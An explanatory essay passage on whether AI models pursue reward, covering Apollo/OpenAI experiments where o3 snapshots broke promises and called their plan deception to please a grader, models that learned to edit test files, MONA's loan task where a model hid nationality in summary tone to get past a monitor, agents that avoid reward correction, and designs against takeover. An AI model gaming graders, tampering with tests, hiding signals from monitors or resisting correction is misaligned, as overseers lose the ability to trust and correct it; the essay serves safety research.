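Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran the most direct test so far. A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell these apart, the researchers changed what a model believed the grader rewarded and watched whether its behaviour changed to match.

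The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so they gave the model no such behaviour to imitate. The researchers could not simply put the preferences in the prompt, because models recognised this as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

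Early attempts described only one party's preference, and they failed. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style tended to conclude that everybody else liked it too. The team therefore made two copies of each model. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other learned the reverse. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy used double quotation marks and $R_2$ is how often the second did, the measure is

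$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1 - R_2}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model sides with the grader. Using odds instead of percentages makes it fair to compare a habit that is already near 0 or 100 per cent with one that has more room to change.

To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the measure identified the right party each time. On three other sets of problems, it wrongly put the grader slightly ahead of the users for the model trained to please users. The team thinks this happened because the training hadn't worked well and the original model already tended to favour the grader.

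They then applied the method to four snapshots of o3 from its capabilities training, before any safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each snapshot to cover every pairing of parties, every feature of style and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding problems, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the other party was users, leadership or a fictional EU law. Pairings without the grader changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on some sets of problems and doubtful on others.

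Following the grader on quotation marks harms no one, so a model might do it merely as a tie-breaker. A further test had higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only by using that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

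| Snapshot of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

Before reading any documents, the late snapshot broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. It nearly always kept its promise when told that the grader rewarded honesty, but being told that leadership demanded honesty made little difference. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

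The model might have treated the grader as the best evidence of what its developers wanted, much as de Font-Reaulx's agent treats reward as evidence of value. A company's grader may be a better guide to its wishes than its speeches. At least one transcript is evidence against this interpretation, since the model notes leadership's view, decides to score well and describes its own plan as deception. But the team chose its published transcripts for effect, so they can't show how common such reasoning is.

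The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files, which is reward tampering because the tests helped produce the reward. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's taste in one feature of style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the tampering one. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so at least in gpt-oss-120b, practice at one way of cheating had made the model more attentive to the grader in general. This is some evidence against the view that training strengthens only narrow habits.

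These results come from a single training run at one company and two retrained open models, on mostly short tasks. The team had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked, so a model that showed no effect might just not have absorbed them. The o3 snapshots are also not the product that OpenAI released. But the difference between 9 and 87 per cent is hard to explain unless the late snapshot's beliefs about what the grader would reward affected its behaviour. In that setting, it looks wrong to say simply that models don't pursue reward because they never see it.

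Turner's definition is stricter. His reward optimizer gives up the task to get the reward, whereas the model in the promise test got both by breaking its promise. The closest example is another hand-picked transcript, in which a user asks for an odd number, the accompanying data show that the grader rewards even numbers, and the model gives an even number. The method also doesn't reveal whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

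It also matters what exactly a model is pursuing. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* distinguishes a classic reward-seeker, which wants a high reward on its current episode (one run at a task), from an AI that pursues reinforcement of each individual action. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* considers an AI that wants a large number in the log file where the reward is stored. Training doesn't strengthen the habit of editing that file if the edits leave the reward used in the training update unchanged. But when passing the tests is the best way the AI has to get a large number, training strengthens this aim along with the good work, and nobody can tell the AI apart from one that wants to do the task well until it can edit the file.

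The most important unknown for Cohen's argument is how far ahead the models care about reward, which none of these experiments measured. A model that cares only about the reward for its current episode has no reason to follow a plan that takes a year to produce any. The late snapshot of o3 would break a promise in order to satisfy its grader on the current task, but a model can do that without caring about any reward after the task ends.

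## Ways of training that remove the reason or the means to seize reward

Cohen's argument needs all of its premises to hold, so engineers can defeat it by making one of them false, for example by training the agent to look only a short way ahead. Some remedies remove the agent's reason to control its reward, or its reason to find out whether control would increase its reward, while others remove its means of getting control. Almost all of them make the agent less useful.

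### A short horizon in a locked room

An agent that values only the next hour's reward gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer than an hour. But if it can stop the timer that ends the hour, it can keep collecting reward. Cohen therefore said on the podcast Hear This Idea that designers should ask how long the agent would need to stop the timer, which may be much less time than it would need to take over the world.

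*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short horizon with a locked room. A human operator sits in the room with the computer, reads the text the agent prints on a screen, and types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. The agent learns from all its past episodes but chooses actions only for the reward in the current one. It might work out how to use the operator to take over the world, but the current episode's rewards would be settled before he could do anything outside. The design therefore denies the premise that the agent can gain control in time to increase its reward.

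A second person, the mentor, chooses the agent's actions in some episodes so that it can learn from them. The more the agent expects to learn from an episode, the more likely it is to hand it over. Writing $p_i$ for the probability that it hands over episode $i$, Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i} p_i^2 < \infty,$$

so the mentor has less and less to do. A probability of $1/i$ would satisfy this condition, for example, and would call on the mentor about 14 times in the first million episodes. They also prove that the agent's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get. They expect it to do far better than that, but have no proof.

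The locked door leaves one gap, which they point out themselves. The rewards are still stored in the computer's memory after the operator leaves. The agent might suspect that the number in a memory cell is what counts, and trick the operator into setting off events outside that lead somebody to change that number. This suspicion is the proximal model again, and a record of honest rewards can't refute it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that an ideal learner such as AIXI would come to believe that its reward depends on which key somebody presses, and more experience would only make it surer, because the belief is true.

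Their solution is to give the agent less initial confidence in models that include such a route. The agent multiplies its initial confidence in each model of the world by $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the amount of memory the model needs to predict events during an episode and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks the world outside. With $\beta = 0.1$, ten extra memory cells cut the initial confidence by a factor of ten billion. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually settles for good on models in which it can't affect its current rewards through the outside world.

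That theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer thin evidence for this. They report that among programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard, the ones for larger environments used more memory. The guarantee also applies only eventually, so the agent might do harm before then. They argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. No real computer could run the algorithm, because the algorithm has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

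The agent could still flatter or deceive the operator to get a high reward. Cohen thinks engineers can tinker with this fault, because it doesn't threaten anyone's survival. Blackmail is more serious, because the agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it full marks, and it wouldn't care whether the damage happened. Cohen and his co-authors reply that the operator could defeat any threat by doing nothing once outside. But the operator would have to know which of his later actions the agent had planned.

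Confining the agent and its operator to a locked room also makes the agent less useful, because the operator has to understand its work before it can help anyone. Cohen acknowledged on the Center for AI Policy's podcast that such an agent couldn't deal with the economy at high speed. It would be of little use to a company that wanted an agent to run its warehouses.

### Approval before the outcome is known

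A team at Google DeepMind proposed a way to keep the short horizon without the room. In *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the agent in situation $s$ learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent never counts later rewards, so any foresight comes from the overseer.

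In the three-step raid on the treat cupboard, an ordinary learner comes to value the first step, walking across the kitchen, because it leads to two hundred treats. With this method, the dog gets only the reward the trainer thinks the walk itself deserves, which is nothing, so it sits for its one treat instead. The method fails if the dog is already standing under an open cupboard, because it can then get two hundred treats in one step by pulling down the bag.

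The team proved that an agent trained this way has no incentive, when it chooses an action, to control any later situation or reward, whereas an ordinary learner has an incentive to control all of them. But the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. The proof also covers only the incentives that training creates, so a model that picked up a long-term goal some other way might still pursue it.

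Two of the three experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. The model trained in the ordinary way wrote tests that were easy to pass and got a high reward for code that did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with a short horizon got a lower reward but wrote better code.

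The other task was to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary learner encoded the nationality in the tone of its summaries. Its summary of a Welsh teacher's finances was favourable, but its summary for an English teacher with identical figures warned of "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary learner's performance dropped sharply. The short-horizon model's performance was unaffected, and was about as good as possible without knowing the nationality.

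A monitor was meant to penalise summaries that revealed nationality, but the researchers once reversed its sign by accident, so it rewarded those summaries instead. The ordinary learner still hid the information in much the same way. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before they trained it. The experiment therefore shows that two steps of training can coordinate a hidden signal, but it is weak evidence that the monitor caused the signal to be hidden.

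The third experiment used the small grid in which an agent can block a camera with a box. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task. But even with large errors, there was some horizon at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

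The approval has to be based on a forecast of an action's results, not on the results themselves. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the job and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. A trainer would have the same problem if they approved of whatever the dog did before it turned up with treats.

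Relying on forecasts rules out good surprises as well as bad ones. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who agreed with those players would have marked it down. The DeepMind team doesn't recommend the method for current systems, where it thinks better monitoring is enough. For later systems, it advises making each step small enough for an overseer to judge, but nobody knows how small that is for an agent much cleverer than its overseer.

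### Judging plans by today's reward function

A designer can also leave the horizon long and change what the agent maximises. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that an agent able to rewrite its own reward function should judge possible futures by the function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. At step $k$, an ordinary agent maximises the first of these sums and Schmidhuber's agent maximises the second:

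$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(s_t;\theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(s_t;\theta_k).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $\theta_t$ is the setting of the reward function at that step, and $m$ is the last step. The only change is that $\theta_k$ stays fixed while the agent simulates the future.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left and gets a reward of 1 for each step of work. It could instead spend one step rewriting its reward function to give 100 per step whatever happens.

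| How the agent judges its plans | Work for ten steps | Rewrite the function first |
|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | 10 | 900 |
| By today's function, expecting to stop work after the rewrite | 10 | 0 |
| By today's function, assuming it will carry on working | 10 | 9 |

Only the agent in the top row tampers. The other two differ in whether they avoid correction. Suppose the current reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and the user, who stands on the direct route, will change it to reward diamonds. Going around the user takes two steps. An agent that foresees how the change will alter its behavior expects to gather no rocks on the direct route, so it prefers the detour, which leaves eight steps for gathering rocks. An agent that assumes it will always gather rocks expects ten steps of gathering on the direct route, so it goes that way. The user then corrects its reward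 function, and it starts gathering diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues find the same difference in their rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent that ignores how a changed reward function would alter its later behavior is easier to correct, but it also won't protect its reward function against accidents. They prove that this agent has no incentive to influence the function if the function affects the world only through the agent's own choices, and if it scores states of the world without regard to what the function later becomes. The first condition could fail if others could read the agent's reward function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

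Holding the reward function fixed deals with an agent that rewrites the function, but not with one that holds a sheet of paper in front of a camera. If the function scores the camera's picture, it already gives a forged picture a high score, so the agent still has a reason to forge one. Everitt and colleagues have a separate design principle for false inputs, and Bill Hibbard had earlier suggested defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. The designer then has to find the part of that model that represents the number on the box rather than the number at the camera, which is hard to do in a large neural network. An agent trained by policy gradients may never use a reward function when it acts, in which case there is no function to hold fixed.

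### Learning what people want

In another group of designs, the agent treats what people tell it as evidence about the reward function they intended. If the agent in the grid believes the user is trustworthy, it goes straight to the user to find out whether to gather rocks or diamonds. It gains nothing by forging the answer, because a forged answer wouldn't tell it what the user wants. Value reinforcement learning, which Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016, applies the same idea to the reward signal. The agent uses the signal to learn a utility function, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to falsify the signal. De Font-Reaulx's agent also treats reward only as evidence of value, but here the agent is deliberately designed to do so.

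The designer has to supply a rule for how strongly each kind of evidence supports each hypothesis. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent can't learn this rule from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. If the rule doesn't account for tampering, the agent will treat tampered evidence as genuine. If the rule is wrong in some other way, the agent may ignore a correction it should accept. An agent that wants more evidence could also interrogate the user by force to get it.

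Another proposed agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed some harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and maximizes reward under that function. Its actual behavior can't change that function, so it has no reason to manipulate the user. But it may disregard a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent gets no reward signal. It watches people act, infers what goal would explain their actions, and pursues that goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne think such an agent faces much the same ambiguity as an ordinary reinforcement learner, as Cohen explained on the Hear This Idea podcast. The people it watched may have been trying to benefit people, but their actions also reliably put records of human-like actions in the machine's memory, so perhaps that was their goal.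 An agent that believed this would take over the machine to keep those records appearing.

Cohen granted that an agent might find this second theory less believable than its counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning, because hardly anyone boils an egg to have it recorded. But someone paid to demonstrate egg-boiling to a robot does boil the egg partly for the recording, and much of the data for such agents could come from people like that.

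### Imitation and its limits

Cohen would prefer to train AIs to imitate people rather than maximise reward, and he exempted imitation from his warning to the MPs. He told his hosts that ideally everyone would ignore his other suggestions and stick to imitation. He added that some safety researchers don't think advanced imitators would be safe, but none of their arguments had convinced him.

However, a good imitator does only about as well as the people it copies. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that predicting people may take more intelligence than people have, but that the imitator would use it only to produce human-level work. Somebody might later retrain the system to use that extra intelligence for another goal. This is worrying because chatbot developers already retrain imitators with reward.

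Quantilisation is a compromise between imitation and maximisation. A quantiliser chooses at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of what a person might do, as measured by expected reward. This makes any given action at most a hundred times more likely than it was for the person. Suppose that seizing control would bring the highest reward of all, and that the model of the person gives it a probability of one in a billion. A maximiser would seize control every time, while the quantiliser would do so once in ten million decisions and otherwise behave like a very capable person.

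A designer might be tempted to choose from a smaller fraction to get better work. The table shows the chance that a single decision leads to a seizure of control.

| Fraction the agent chooses from | Model gives seizure one in a billion | Model gives seizure one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10 per cent | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Best 1 per cent | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best millionth | 1 in 1,000 | Certain |
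| Best trillionth | Certain | Certain |

Cohen thought that even choosing from the best trillionth of actions would be unlikely to lead to a takeover if the imitation were exact, since the person would never attempt one. But a learned imitation is never exact, because real situations are always slightly new and a sensible predictor has to leave some probability for actions it can't rule out. If it gives some bizarre plan a probability of one in a million, a one-in-a-trillion quantiliser can choose that plan, and the agent is then just maximising. The small chance of a seizure also adds up over many decisions. At one in ten million per decision, the risk over a million decisions is nearly 10 per cent.

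The same weakness affects a common way of training chatbots, which rewards good answers and penalises the model for drifting from a trusted original. Engineers often measure this drift in bits. Always following a plan to which the original gave a one-in-a-million chance adds only about 20 bits of drift. A penalty that allows a tenth of a bit per word allows 100 bits over a thousand words, which is more than enough for such a plan. Staying close to a trusted policy therefore protects well against actions to which the policy gave practically no chance, but poorly against actions to which it gave a small chance because it was uncertain.

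Cohen has worked on an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for another demonstration. This closes the gap that the quantiliser exploits, but a person has to be available to demonstrate, and the imitator would need to ask often early on.

### Agents that expect the worst

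The pessimistic agent that Cohen designed does not satisfy the assumption that an advanced agent will run a worthwhile test. It keeps a set of plausible models of the world and judges each action by the model that predicts the worst result. Suppose the agent that could put paper in front of a camera has 1,000 steps left and gets a reward of 0.7 for each step of obedience. Obedience is worth 700 on either model. The test takes one step, so if the distal model is right, testing brings only 699.3. An ordinary planner that gives the proximal model a 10 per cent chance values the test at 729.3 and runs it. The pessimistic agent values the test at 699.3, which is less than 700, so it keeps obeying.

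When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act for it. It sees that the mentor's actions don't end in disaster, and it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen expects it to do somewhat better, because some new actions are so similar to familiar ones that no plausible model predicts harm. How much better depends on how pessimistic the designer makes the agent. A very pessimistic agent would never try a new drug or an unfamiliar route to work.

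Pessimism stops the agent from running the test, but an accident could provide the same evidence. If dirt on the lens changes the reward while the number on the box stays the same, the distal model may drop out of the plausible set, removing one reason for the agent to leave the camera alone. The agent might still hold back because another model predicts that people would switch it off, but this protection depends on that model's estimate of what people could do.

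Cohen's original version was a mathematical ideal. When he spoke on the podcast Hear This Idea, he was struggling to get a practical version to work, though other researchers had already built a design in which two neural networks compete.

### A better latch

Trainers can also protect the reward process itself, as a dog owner might put a latch on the treat cupboard. This makes it harder for an agent to test whether it can seize reward, and less likely that an attempt succeeds. In an earlier example, an agent with 10,000 steps left tried to seize control only if its chance of success was above about 81 per cent. A latch that cuts the chance from 95 to 50 per cent is enough to make that agent do its job, without changing its goal of getting reward.

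Blocking tampering is especially useful during training, because an agent that never succeeds in tampering doesn't get the reward that would turn it into a habit. Højmark and colleagues found that a model which had practised editing its test files became more attentive to the grader in general, so keeping those files out of reach may prevent other bad habits too.

But securing the reward doesn't remove the agent's reason to seize it. Trainers have to find every weakness first, because a more capable agent may exploit any one they miss. Monitoring the agent has a similar limit if the monitor's reports feed back into training. *MONA*, a DeepMind paper, gives the example of a scanner that looks for malicious code. If training penalises the agent whenever the scanner finds some, the agent may learn to disguise the code rather than stop writing it. The paper compares this to breeding resistant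 bacteria with a weak antibiotic. Trainers can avoid some of the problem by keeping one monitor out of training and using it only to decide whether to stop.

### Forbidding the agent

Every remedy so far has a drawback, and a company that accepts it may lose business to one that doesn't. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) therefore proposes laws that would bar developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Governments would also strictly control the resources needed to build such agents, and reporting would be mandatory.

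They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. Reinforcement learners with long horizons are the main example. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the law would also need measurable stand-ins for capability, and that legislators should relax it once researchers know how to make such agents safe. He supports the law because he distrusts safety tests. He imagined years of papers showing that some trick exposes dangerous agents, none of which would apply to the first agent that recognizes the trick.

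The most obvious objection to the ban is that it would also cover harmless systems. Cohen conceded this, and said that some long-term planning agents would be "magnificent" if anyone knew how to build them. The definition could cover an agent that plans a decade of cancer research as well as one that plans to seize a power grid. The ban would then prevent some useful research, and how much of that loss is acceptable depends on how likely the six premises are to hold.

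The definition also depends on what an algorithm is designed to do, but training can produce abilities that nobody designed. Cohen described chatbots as an "unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners but strong mainly because they imitate text. A developer could truthfully say it had designed a system to answer questions, even if long training on difficult tasks had taught the system to plan. Regulators would have to look at the training method or at behaviour, and Cohen thinks they can't trust behaviour. A ban in one country also wouldn't stop developers elsewhere, although controls on scarce computing hardware might slow them down.

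No law in force in October 2026 appears to ban an AI system because it plans over a long horizon. California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of very expensive models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems mainly by use, and general-purpose models by capability, with training computation as a rough guide. A developer could comply with rules like these and still build the kind of agent that Cohen and his co-authors want to forbid.
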